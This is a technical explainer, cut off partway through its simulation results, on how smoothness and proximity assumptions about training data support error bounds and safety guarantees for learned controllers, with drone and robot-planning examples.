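# Smoothness and Proximity Assumptions on Training Data in Learned Controllers

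## What a learned controller assumes about its training data

A controller turns measurements of a machine's present condition into commands for its motors, valves or heaters. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from the equations of physics. In a *learned controller*, at least one component is a function fitted to recorded data, such as flight logs, simulator runs or expert demonstrations. The data are finite, and the machine in operation almost never meets exactly the conditions that were recorded. Any guarantee about its behaviour in other conditions therefore needs two assumptions. The *smoothness assumption* limits how fast the relevant functions change. The *proximity assumption* is that the conditions the machine meets in operation lie close to recorded ones, or come from nearly the same distribution.

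### A drone and its closed loop

Take a drone that has to hold its altitude at 25 metres. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give a model of one that moves only up and down. Its *state* x is a pair of numbers, altitude and vertical speed. The *control input* u is the thrust, between −30 and 30 newtons. Every 0.05 seconds a rule f, the *dynamics*, gives the next state from the present state and the input. For a drone of one kilogram, leaving out small random disturbances, the rule is:

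- next altitude = altitude + 0.05 × speed
- next speed = speed + 0.05 × (thrust − 9.81 − 0.0001 × speed³)

The 9.81 is gravity and the cubic term is air drag. A *policy* is a rule that sets the input based on the state, for instance "9.81 newtons at the target, more when the drone is low or sinking". The resulting thrust moves the drone, which changes the state the policy uses next. The drone and policy together form the *closed loop*.

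Worn propellers, falling battery voltage and turbulence near the ground make it hard to write exact equations for a real drone, so engineers may fit a *learned model* g that approximates f, and plan with g.

They may also fit the policy itself. Alsmeier and colleagues do this for speed, training a small neural network to copy an expert. The expert is model predictive control (MPC), a program that at every step works out the best thrusts for the next 30 steps and applies only the first. On a laptop, MPC took 42 milliseconds on average and 214 at worst, but the drone needs a decision every 50. The network took about half a millisecond.

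The third thing an engineer can learn is a *certificate*, a function whose properties prove something about the closed loop. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, so the state converges to the target. Alsmeier and colleagues use 74.6d² + 32.0dv + 11.1v² as a Lyapunov function near the target, where d is the distance above 25 metres and v is the speed. A barrier function, which proves safety, is non-negative on a safe set and cannot drop below zero in one step. When no one can write down such a function, an engineer can train a network to serve as one. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a Lyapunov function and a policy together, with a safety margin in the training objective because the number of training samples is finite.

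*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is now a wide range of methods, marking ten years of conference sessions and 182 papers. Some methods learn a dynamics model with linear regression, neural networks, or Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with an uncertainty. Others compute a controller directly from recorded data, mostly for systems known to be linear. Still others learn the policy by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning), by imitating a human or an MPC program, or by tuning a few settings in a conventional controller. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees for each family. They give "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model, and stress that stability guarantees for the rest hold only under their respective assumptions.

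### Why exact measurements leave the gaps open

A drone starts at rest at 25 metres, and only its thrust varies, for a single step. A graph shows thrust on the horizontal axis and the drone's velocity 0.05 seconds later on the vertical axis. Two error-free measurements show that 9 newtons gives −4.05 centimetres per second and 10 newtons gives +0.95. What is the velocity at 9.5 newtons?

A straight line through the two dots gives −1.55. Another curve follows that line up to 9.4 newtons, rises to 500 centimetres per second at 9.5, and returns to the line at 9.6. It passes through the same two dots, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either curve. A third measurement at 9.5 would settle the value there but leave the same question open at 9.25 and 9.75, and adding more measurements would still leave gaps between them.

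Assuming that physical systems do not jump would not rule out the spike, because the curve with the spike is also continuous. Continuity means that outputs approach each other as inputs do, but it sets no limit on how close the inputs must come before this happens, so a continuous curve could have a spike only a thousandth of a newton wide.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2024) make this argument in *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems*. They coined "datatic" for control that describes a system by data samples alone, with no fitted model. They want to decide from such samples whether a given policy is stable, but the data can be insufficient even at recorded states. The log may contain the drone at rest under 9 newtons, for example, but not under the 9.5 that the policy would apply. They argue that continuity of f does not help, because it does not limit the derivatives, so the outcome at the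 policy's input can differ greatly from the outcome at a recorded input close to it. Requiring f to have continuous derivatives would be enough, since that bounds the rate of change on a closed and bounded region, but they make the weaker assumption that the rate of change is bounded. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) also starts from the premise that predicting a function at unobserved inputs requires prior assumptions.

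More data from the same states and inputs would not help. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which concerns fitting a simulator's physical parameters to a fixed log, points out that no method can distinguish parameter values that predict the same behaviour for every state and input the log covers. For example, every drag coefficient perfectly fits a log of a drone that never moves. At 1 metre per second, doubling the coefficient changes the speed at the next time step by five millionths of a metre per second, which is too little for any sensor on the drone to detect. At 25 metres per second, the same doubling adds 1.6 newtons of drag.

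Assumptions other than smoothness can also support predictions where there are no data. If the drone had no drag and thrust were measured relative to its hovering value of 9.81, its dynamics would be linear, and three linearly independent recordings would determine them everywhere. Schoellig and colleagues show the benefits and risks of assuming such structure with a car on bumpy ground whose height profile is a cosine, where one stretch has no measurements. A regression on periodic functions that match the terrain predicts the missing stretch well. A Gaussian process with less prior information about the shape gives a wider band of uncertainty there. With the wrong functions or settings, both methods can be biased and overconfident. Prediction across the gap therefore depends on some assumption, and a bound on the rate of change is attractive because it is a weak one.

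### The Lipschitz constant and dispersion

A number L is a *Lipschitz constant* of a function h on some region if, for any two inputs a and b in that region,

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

where the bars denote length. Outputs differ by at most L times the distance between inputs. For the drone, one extra newton changes the next speed by 0.05 metres per second, so 0.05 is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to thrust. The curve with the spike climbs 5 metres per second within a tenth of a newton. It would need a constant of about 50, a thousand times larger.

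With a cap in place, the two dots limit the possible values between them. An engineer who does not know the true 0.05 might assume 0.1 to be careful, which is 10 centimetres per second for each newton. The point at 9.5 newtons is half a newton from each dot, so its value lies within 5 centimetres per second of both. The dot at 9 newtons puts the value between −9.05 and +0.95, and the dot at 10 puts it between −4.05 and +5.95, so it must lie between −4.05 and +0.95. Yang and colleagues do the same in higher dimensions, where each recorded point confines the unknown value to a ball and the value must lie in the intersection of all the balls.

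Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, but less informative. The constant depends on the function, the region and the units. A distance between two drone states mixes metres with metres per second, so rescaling one of them changes L. The constants can also be very different within a single closed loop. Alsmeier and colleagues give 1.05 for the drone's dynamics with respect to the state, but about 20 for the MPC policy, meaning that the thrust may change by up to 20 newtons over one unit of distance.

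*Dispersion* measures how well the data cover a region. It is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest data point. *Dispersion definition* (LaValle, 2020) also describes it as the radius of the largest ball that contains no sample. Measurements at every whole newton from 0 to 30 have a dispersion of 0.5. Deleting the readings at 14 and 15 triples it to 1.5, although 29 of the 31 readings remain. Adding a million readings at 20 newtons would not reduce it.

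*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) defines dispersion over pairs of state and input, which are the relevant points for a learned model. A state recorded a thousand times under one thrust can therefore still be far from the data under another. For a policy, only the states matter, but the number needed still grows quickly. Alsmeier and colleagues needed 1,231,052 recorded states to reduce the dispersion for their two-dimensional drone to 0.0222.

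### Close in distance or alike in distribution

Dispersion treats proximity as a worst-case requirement that every point of the region be close to the data. Statistical learning theory mostly assumes instead that the training points and the points met later are drawn independently from the same distribution. Individual points may then be far from any data, provided that this is rare.

Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, builds on an inequality of this type. Let the loss, a measure of error, lie between 0 and M. Let η be the most that the loss at any point can change when someone swaps one of the N training samples for another. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new sample exceeds the average training loss by at most

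η + (Nη + M) √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

With 1,000 samples, η = 0.001, M = 1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 0.16. Fabiani uses smoothness to bound η, through limits on how fast the learned function and the loss can change.

This bounds an average over the training distribution, which is a weak guarantee for flight. The drone makes 20 decisions a second, so a policy that is badly wrong on one state in a thousand would meet a bad state about every 50 seconds if the states were independent draws. But each state depends on the one before. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) gives this dependence as a reason to avoid distributional assumptions altogether, since control problems typically violate them.

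The closed loop is what makes both forms of proximity harder to secure here than in ordinary prediction. A program that mislabels one photograph does not thereby change the next photograph. If the drone's policy gives too little thrust, the drone is lower and sinking faster 0.05 seconds later, and that is the state the policy must handle next. Fabiani writes the learned policy as the intended policy plus an error e. In a system with linear dynamics the next state is then

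x⁺ = Ax + BΦ(y) + Be(y)

where Φ is the intended policy, y is the measurement, and A and B are fixed matrices. The error acts like a gust of wind whose strength depends on where the drone is. It has to be small at every measurement the closed loop can produce, and a small average error on the training set does not ensure that. Errors can push the state away from the data, where further errors may be larger.

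Learned certificates have the same problem. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) notes that a Lyapunov function fitted to the states visited so far may fail on states that later policies reach. Each policy improvement can move the drone into states where nobody has checked the certificate.

### What a guarantee is

A guarantee for a learned controller is a conditional statement: if the functions are this smooth, and if the states stay this close to the data, then the error, the path or the stability of the system is within such a limit. The drone policy of Alsmeier and colleagues is a good specimen because every condition has a number. They prove that the network's thrust is within 3 newtons of the MPC thrust if

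- the network is within 2 newtons of MPC at every recorded state,
- the MPC policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most 20 and the network one of at most 25, and
- some recorded state lies within 0.0222 of the drone's present state, in the same smooth region of the MPC policy.

The MPC program was designed to tolerate errors of 3 newtons, so under some further technical conditions the network, like the program, keeps the system stable and within the altitude and speed limits.

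These conditions are not equally well supported. The fit at the recorded states can be checked directly, and the largest error there was 1.92 newtons. Alsmeier and colleagues state that this fit alone implies nothing beyond the samples. Coverage holds by construction, but they had to estimate the extent of the region it applies to. The figure of 20 is less certain because it is a numerical estimate of 19.9, rounded up. If the estimate missed a steeper part of the MPC policy, the bound would be invalid there. They also simulated 100 flights of 15 seconds, in which the error never exceeded 3 newtons. This is consistent with the conditions, but it covers only the states those flights passed through.

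Knuth and colleagues face the same issue with a learned model instead of a learned policy. They prove that a robot following a path planned with the model avoids obstacles and reaches its goal if their estimate of a Lipschitz constant is valid. They also have to make that estimate from samples.

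## How smoothness and proximity bound a model's error between data points

An engineer can measure the error of a learned model g only at recorded states and inputs, because the true next state is known only there. Smoothness and proximity assumptions let the engineer use these measurements to bound the error at unrecorded points. The argument takes one line of algebra, and most of the bounds in this field are variants of it.

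### From one data point to a whole region

Write z for a state together with an input, and z̄ for a recorded one. Adding and subtracting the error at z̄ changes nothing:

f(z) − g(z) = [(f − g)(z) − (f − g)(z̄)] + (f − g)(z̄)

The triangle inequality says that a sum of two vectors is at most as long as their two lengths added together. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, the square bracket has length at most L‖z − z̄‖, so

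‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖f(z̄) − g(z̄)‖

The first term is smoothness times proximity. The second is the error at the recorded point, which the engineer can measure.

The inequality holds for every recorded point, so the engineer may use the point that gives the smallest bound, which may not be the nearest. For example, with L = 0.2, a point at distance 0.1 where the model is off by 0.1 gives a bound of 0.12, while a point at distance 0.3 where the model is off by 0.01 gives 0.07.

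To cover a whole region, Knuth and colleagues replace the distance with the dispersion b and the error at one point with the largest training error e:

ε = L·b + e

The model's prediction of the next state is off by at most ε everywhere in the region. The worked example uses a straight line as the learned model of a system with one state and no input, on the interval from −1 to 2. In this example, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186.

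Well over half of that comes from the training error. Filling the interval with more data would shrink b, but ε cannot fall below 0.116 unless the engineer replaces the straight line with a better model. Outside this interval, L may be larger.

The derivation treats the recorded next states as exact. If sensors can be off by some known amount, the engineer has to add that amount to e.

### Why the slope of the error matters more than the slope of the dynamics

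L in the bound is a constant of f − g, which can be very different from a constant of f. In the worst case, the two functions slope in opposite directions and their constants add up. If f and g share a constant, the error is then at most twice that constant times the distance to the nearest data point, plus the noise. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) call this the trivial bound in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*.

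The guarantee for the drone policy in the previous section has this form, with the expert as f and the network as g. The two constants add up to 45, and multiplying that by the dispersion of 0.0222 gives 1 newton. Adding the 2 newtons allowed at the recorded states brings the total to 3. If someone could show that the *difference* between the two policies has a constant of 5, a dispersion of 0.2 would be enough for the same guarantee. In two dimensions, that would require about 15,000 recorded states instead of 1.2 million.

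A difference can be that flat when the model already contains most of the physics. Suppose g matches the drone's equations exactly except that it omits air drag. The dynamics have a constant of 1.05 with respect to the state, mostly because the next altitude and speed are close to the present ones. The model reproduces all of that, so the error is just the missing drag term, 0.05 × 0.0001 × speed³, whose slope at 25 metres per second is about 0.0094. At one metre per second from the nearest data point, the trivial bound allows the error to be 2.1 units larger than at that point, while the bound based on the error's own constant allows it to be only 0.0094 larger.

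Engineers exploit this. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) writes the dynamics as a known nominal model, such as one derived from first principles, plus an unknown model error, and fits only the error to data. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same split for linear regression and neural networks.

The difference f − g can also be steeper than f. Suppose f is flat and g is a flexible network that passes through every data point but oscillates between them. The training error is zero, but f − g is as steep as the oscillations. A model that fits the data perfectly can therefore have a worse error bound than one that fits less well but has a smaller L.

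Because f is unknown, nobody can compute the constant of f − g directly, and any estimate from samples needs its own justification (see "Testing the smoothness assumption").

Bounds on higher derivatives make the error bound shrink faster as data points get closer together. When a model draws a straight line between two exact measurements, its error at any point between them is at most M/2 times the product of the distances to the two measurements, where M bounds the true function's second derivative. Ataei and colleagues build on this classical result. For measurements a distance h apart, the error is at most M·h²/8, so halving the spacing quarters the bound, whereas with a Lipschitz constant it only halves the distance term. The assumption is stronger, because a function with a corner can have a Lipschitz constant but has no finite M.

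Ataei and colleagues apply such results to networks in which an ordinary neural network feeds into splines (piecewise polynomials). They multiply the first block's error by the second block's Lipschitz constant to account for how the error carries through. The guarantee still depends on the assumed constants. In their earlier design, which had no principled way to divide the overall constant among the layers, the true value fell outside the worst-case bound in up to 8.2% of cases.

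### Cones around the measurements

It is possible to do without a fitted model altogether. The previous section did this with two exact readings of the drone's velocity and a Lipschitz constant L of f itself. Each reading confines f to a cone that widens with distance, and f lies where the cones overlap. With noise of at most δ, the cones start out with a thickness of δ on either side. In the notation of Maddalena and Jones, in *Learning Non-Parametric Models with Guarantees*, the resulting ceiling and floor for measurements yᵢ at points xᵢ are

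- ceiling(x) = the smallest of yᵢ + δ + L‖x − xᵢ‖ over all i
- floor(x) = the largest of yᵢ − δ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ over all i

In the drone example, if the sensor readings are exact, the velocity at 9.5 newtons is between −4.05 and +0.95 centimetres per second. If the readings can be off by 1 centimetre per second, the range widens to −5.05 to +1.95.

The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the ceiling and the floor. Its error is at most L times the distance to the nearest measurement, plus δ. This is the earlier inequality without the trivial bound's factor of 2, which disappears because the guess is halfway between the two limits. Control engineers call this method set-membership identification. It is also called Lipschitz interpolation, or kinky inference because the midpoint function has kinks.

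The band narrows when measurement errors happen to fall near the limits of the noise, and averaging plays no part. Suppose two readings at the same thrust differ by 1.8 when the noise is at most 1 in either direction. Then one reading must be almost as high as it can be and the other almost as low, so the true value is known to within 0.1. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that the largest error anywhere in a bounded region goes to zero in probability as the measurements become dense. The proof requires L to be at least the true Lipschitz constant, and the noise to have some chance of coming arbitrarily close to both of its limits. Convergence is faster when the noise comes close to those limits more often.

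δ itself may be unknown. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) describes a way to choose it: take the smallest δ for which the ceiling stays above the floor at every measurement, then multiply by a factor slightly above 1.

The kinks are a problem in practice because MPC programs rely heavily on derivatives. In 2020 Maddalena and Jones instead fitted a smooth function, requiring it to pass within δ of every measurement and to respect L at several thousand random points. They tried both methods on a simulated unicycle with 300 noisy samples. The smooth model's typical error was more than 80% lower than the midpoint's, and an MPC step took 0.29 seconds on average instead of 3.9. But its guaranteed error was 13 to 20% larger, because no predictor can beat the midpoint in the worst case, even if it is far more accurate on the true function. Huang and colleagues list later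 variants that use local Lipschitz constants, need less computation, or estimate the constant from the data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses the same principle to build a safety certificate from recorded transitions without a model.

### Gaussian processes and the RKHS norm

A Gaussian process predicts by similarity. The engineer chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values at two points should go together. A common choice, which *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) uses for unknown dynamics, is the squared-exponential kernel. In one dimension it is

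k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)

Here s sets the typical height of the function, and the length scale l is roughly the distance over which its values stay similar. The method uses the data and the kernel to compute a prediction μ(x), called the posterior mean, and a posterior standard deviation σ(x).

The bound depends on proximity through σ. With s = l = 1 and a single exact measurement, σ at a distance d from that measurement is √(1 − exp(−d²)), which is 0.10 at d = 0.1, 0.47 at 0.5, and practically 1 at 3. σ grows in proportion to distance close to the data and levels off at s far away.

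It would be tempting to take μ ± 2σ as an error bound, but that describes functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, and a drone has only one set of dynamics. A safety argument needs a bound for that fixed function which holds at all points simultaneously, with the noise as the only source of chance. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, all common bounds of this type have the form

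|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

(δ is now a probability of failure). One valid choice of the factor is

β = ‖f‖ₖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

K is the table of kernel values between the data points, λ is the noise variance used in the fit, and R limits how widely the noise spreads. The smoothness of f affects the bound through the remaining term, ‖f‖ₖ, which is the *RKHS norm* of f.

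A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of functions formed by weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, along with the limits of such sums. A function Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) has squared norm Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs. If s = 1, a single kernel bump of height 1 has norm 1. Making a function change quickly between nearby points requires subtracting large bumps that almost cancel, which makes the norm large.

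Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, makes this precise with a short proof that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · dₖ(x, x′), where dₖ(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

The RKHS norm is thus a Lipschitz constant with respect to the kernel distance. With s = l = 1, two points 0.1 apart have a kernel distance of almost exactly 0.1, so a function that changes by 1 between them must have a norm of at least 10. If the points are 1 apart, a norm of 1.13 could be enough.

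For the squared-exponential kernel, the kernel distance dₖ is at most s/l times the ordinary distance, so a bound on the norm implies an ordinary Lipschitz constant of ‖f‖ₖ·s/l. Other kernels may not give such a constant. With k = exp(−|x − x′|), the kernel distance between points 0.01 apart is 0.14, and functions in the space may change with the square root of distance, so their slope can grow without bound as the distance shrinks. Fiedler warns that a Lipschitz continuous kernel does not by itself make the functions Lipschitz continuous.

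A bound on the norm is a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant. It also limits the height of f, which is why the error bound can level off far from the data while a cone keeps widening. For the squared-exponential kernel, it excludes every function with a corner, however gentle. In return, the data tighten the error bound more. Halfway between two exact measurements one unit apart, σ is 0.17, compared with 0.47 for only one of them. With cones, if the two measurements agree, the second doesn't change the half-width at that point, which stays at L/2.

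Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the two sources of error that β·σ lumps together. Their bound is

B·σ̃(x) + a noise term

where B is an assumed upper limit on the RKHS norm and σ̃ is the part of σ due to missing data. The first term is the counterpart of L times distance. The second depends on what the engineer can assume about the noise. Suppose 100 grid points cover the region finely enough and the bound has to hold with 95% probability. The main noise multiplier is then 4.2 if the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and 63 if only its variance is known.

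All of this requires a value for B, which Fiedler and colleagues call very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. The section "When the system or the controller is not smooth enough" covers what happens when that value is wrong.

### When the data and the operation differ in distribution

The bounds so far compare points. A similar one compares distributions, using the *Wasserstein distance*. Imagine the training distribution as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into the distribution met in operation. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance each grain travels under the most economical plan. If a loss function ℓ has Lipschitz constant L, then

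|average of ℓ in operation − average of ℓ in training| ≤ L·W

Moving a grain of probability mass changes its loss by at most L times the distance moved, so averaging over all grains shows that the average loss changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance W. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) derives this bound from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which states that W is exactly the largest difference in averages between the two distributions that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce. The bound has little slack. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the average loss under the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution rises by exactly L times that distance if, for example, the loss keeps climbing at slope L far from the data.

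For the drone model without drag, let the loss be the size of the prediction error. If every recorded speed is shifted up by 2 metres per second in operation, but none exceeds 25 metres per second, then W is 2 and the average error rises by at most 0.019 metres per second. If the loss were the squared error, L would have to be larger wherever the error is large.

W can be the same in two situations that are very different for a pilot. It is 0.5 if 99% of states are where they were in training and 1% lie 50 units away, and it is also 0.5 if every state has moved by half a unit.

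### A small average error and a large worst one

Ordinary generalisation bounds, like the one from Fabiani in the previous section, limit the average error on new draws from the training distribution. The Wasserstein inequality extends them to a shifted distribution, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses it to do this, adding L·W to the usual terms. The extended bound still applies only to the average error and does not limit the error at the worst point, which the bound ε = L·b + e is meant to control.

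A model's largest error can be much greater than its average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

A Lipschitz constant connects the maximum error to the average error, but the connection weakens quickly with dimension. Suppose the error f − g reaches 0.1 somewhere inside a unit cube and has Lipschitz constant 1, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). Then the error is at least 0.05 throughout a small cube of side 0.1 around that point. In one dimension, the small cube fills a tenth of the space, and at least one of a handful of random test points would probably fall inside it. In twelve dimensions,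 it fills a trillionth of the space, so a test set of a million points would almost certainly miss it, and the error there would barely affect the average.

Berner and colleagues also prove that no training algorithm can avoid this for neural networks in general, even one that chooses its sample points adaptively. To recover any network with 15 input variables, seven layers of width up to 45 and weights bounded by 2, to within 1/1024 at every input, an algorithm would need more samples than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of samples needed for a small average squared error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) also distinguishes being right on average from being right on every input, and notes that giving every input some probability in the training distribution is far from sufficient for the latter.

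### How many data points the bound needs

The same unit cube shows what the worst-case bound costs. Let the error have L = 1 in the maximum norm, let the model be exact at every data point, and require an error of at most 0.05 everywhere. The dispersion then has to be 0.05, so each data point takes care of a cube of side 0.1. Ten of these fit along each edge, which makes 10^d points in d dimensions:

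| Dimensions (state and input together) | Data points | Recording time at 20 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 14 hours |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 1,600 years |

A drone that can move and tilt freely already has twelve state dimensions, with three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, before counting any inputs.

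Under the same assumptions, no method can guarantee accuracy to within 0.05 with fewer points. Some location would then be more than 0.05 away from every data point. The true error could have an upward or downward bump there, with slope 1 and a height of more than 0.05, and still be zero at every data point. Any correction a method applies at that location would be off by more than 0.05 in one of the two cases.

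For Gaussian processes, the dimension affects the error bound mainly through the term B·σ̃, because σ̃ stays near its maximum wherever there are no data within about a length scale. Teutsch and colleagues also need a grid over the region, but the noise multiplier for Gaussian-like noise depends on the grid's size only through a logarithm. Going from 100 grid points to a trillion raises the multiplier from 4.2 to 8.

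The most effective way to reduce the number of data points needed is to make L smaller. In the cube, L = 0.2 would permit a dispersion of 0.25, which takes two points along each edge, or 4,096 points in twelve dimensions. With L = 0.1, a single point at the center would be enough in any number of dimensions. This is the strongest argument for starting from a good physical model and learning only what it leaves out.

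A second idea is that functions are rarely steep everywhere. In *Functions with average smoothness*, Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020) start from the rule of thumb that learning a function with Lipschitz constant L to a fixed precision takes on the order of L^d examples. They define the local slope at each point x as the slope of the steepest straight line from x to any other point on the graph, and show that a suitable average of these slopes can essentially replace L. For example, a step from 0 to 1 in the middle of the unit interval has an infinite Lipschitz constant, but its average slope is only 2 by one of their two averages.

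Ashlagi and colleagues bound only the *average* error, which is a limitation for control. The saving comes from allowing the model to be wrong where the function is steep, as long as such places are rare under the sampling distribution. The bound therefore doesn't protect a controller that spends its time near the step. Local Lipschitz constants offer a worst-case alternative. The engineer samples densely where the function is steep and sparsely elsewhere, but has to know in advance where the steep places are.

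Low-dimensional structure also helps with the worst case. Ashlagi and colleagues measure dimension by how many half-sized balls it takes to cover a ball, and the number of data points needed for a given dispersion grows with this dimension, regardless of the number of coordinates. If a robot arm repeats one family of movements described by two numbers, such as the position on a table of the object it picks up, its states lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the larger space. The data only have to cover that surface, so the exponent is 2.

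The arm must then stay near that surface. A state at distance r from it adds up to L·r to the error bound, so the bound is useful only for small deviations. The same holds for any learned model whose data cover only part of the space. Knuth and colleagues accept this limit and, instead of trying to cover the whole space, define a trusted domain as a union of balls around training points, with a single value of ε throughout. They rely on the planner to keep the robot inside that domain.

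## From a bounded model error to a safe planned path

A path can be unsafe even when the error of each predicted step is at most ε, because errors can add up over hundreds of steps and the robot may drift to states where ε no longer applies. In 2020 Knuth and colleagues built a planner, LMTD-RRT ("learned models in trusted domains"), that deals with both problems. It uses only states and inputs close to recorded ones, and it accepts a step only if the robot, while taking it, could correct the previous step's error.

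A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) is a standard search method. The program starts a tree at the robot's initial state. It picks a random state, finds the nearest node of the tree, samples several random inputs, and uses the learned model g to predict where each would lead from that node. The best result becomes a new node. Once a branch reaches the goal, the inputs along it are the plan. An ordinary RRT checks only for collisions, so the tree can grow into states where the model is wrong, and the model's errors can make those states look like shortcuts.

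### Keeping the plan inside the trusted domain

The trusted domain D is a union of balls of radius r around training points. Each point pairs a state with an input, so D restricts the robot's inputs as well as its states. Knuth and colleagues first discard the training points that the model fits worst, which lowers the largest training error e but shrinks D.

Inside D, the true next state lies within ε of the prediction. The plan therefore has to stay at least ε from the edge of D, or a single step's error could take the robot outside D.

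Checking this is awkward in general because the ball of radius ε around a planned point has to fit inside D, and it may take many of D's overlapping balls to cover it. The check is easier when r is larger than ε. If the planned point lies within r − ε of some training point, then anything within ε of the planned point is within (r − ε) + ε = r of that training point, so the whole ε-ball fits inside one ball of D. The program only has to find the nearest training point and check that it is within r − ε.

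The catch is that a larger r also makes ε larger. No point of D is farther than r from a training point, so the dispersion b is at most r, and the error bound from the previous section becomes

ε = L·b + e ≤ L·r + e

To be sure that r > ε, the engineer needs r > L·r + e, or equivalently r(1 − L) > e. If L < 1, every radius r > e/(1 − L) works. If L is 1 or more, no radius works, because each extra centimetre of radius adds at least a centimetre to the error bound.

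With L = 0.2 and e = 0.1, for example, r must exceed 0.125. A radius of 0.2 gives ε ≤ 0.14, so the plan may stray 0.06 from the data. A radius of 0.5 gives ε ≤ 0.2, so the plan may stray 0.3. But L may be larger on a larger domain, so the program has to re-estimate L whenever it increases r, and it gives up if L reaches 1.

The trivial bound from the previous section gives the altitude drone a constant of 2.1, so no trusted domain would meet the condition. The error's own constant, about 0.01 for the model that omits only air drag, meets it easily.

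### Correcting each error in one step

If the robot simply applied the planned inputs one after another, it would be up to ε off after the first step. The next input would then act on a state it was not meant for, and the deviation could grow until the robot left D. Knuth and colleagues prevent this with feedback. They require a learned model of the form

g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u

where g₁(x) is a matrix. Both parts can be neural networks in x, but the input enters linearly. When the plan has the robot at xₖ and it is really at x̃ₖ, the controller solves

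g₀(x̃ₖ) + g₁(x̃ₖ)ũₖ = xₖ₊₁

for a corrected input ũₖ, so that the model predicts a return to the plan in one step. There is one equation for each state variable and one unknown for each input. In general, a solution exists only if there are at least as many inputs as state variables.

At planning time, x̃ₖ is still unknown, except that it will be within ε of xₖ. Over that distance g₀ can change by at most L₀ε and g₁ by at most L₁ε, where L₀ and L₁ are their Lipschitz constants. A standard result on perturbed linear equations then limits the correction:

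‖ũₖ − uₖ‖ ≤ G(L₁ε‖uₖ‖ + L₀ε) / (1 − G·L₁ε)

G is the norm of the pseudo-inverse of g₁(xₖ), and it is large when the inputs have little effect on the state. If the denominator is not positive, the equations may have no solution, and the planner discards the step. It also discards steps where the correction could exceed the motors' limits. For a robot whose next position is its current position plus 0.1 times a speed command, G is 10. Correcting a 0.02-metre error then requires changing the speed command by 0.2 metres per second, so the plan cannot use the robot's full speed.

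The proof that the robot stays near the plan is an induction:

- The robot starts at x₀, where the model predicts x₁. The true next state is within ε of that.
- Suppose the robot is within ε of xₖ. A correction exists, so the model predicts that it will land exactly on xₖ₊₁. The true next state is within ε of that.

Each new error replaces the old one instead of adding to it, so the robot is within ε of the plan at every step, however long the plan is. To avoid collisions, the planner keeps every planned state at least ε away from obstacles. It also checks that the robot can step from the final planned state back to that same state, which keeps the robot within ε plus the goal tolerance of the goal from then on.

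This argument has a small gap. The second step applies the bound ε at the corrected pair (x̃ₖ, ũₖ), so this pair must also lie in D. The planner leaves room for a total shift of ε around the planned pair, but the state alone can shift by that much, and the input shifts too. In the example with the speed command, the input shifts ten times as much as the state. A 2021 successor, described below, leaves room for both shifts.

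### Results in simulation

Knuth and colleagues compared the planner with an ordinary RRT on three simulated systems. The RRT used the same kind of learned model but ignored the trusted domain and the feedback condition.

- The two-dimensional system has sinusoidal dynamics and two inputs. The 9,000 training points came from an L-shaped region, and the test used 70 random pairs of start and goal.
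- The quadrotor is a simplified one with six state variables and six inputs that set its velocities directly. It had 9 million training points from near hover, and 100 pairs of start and goal.
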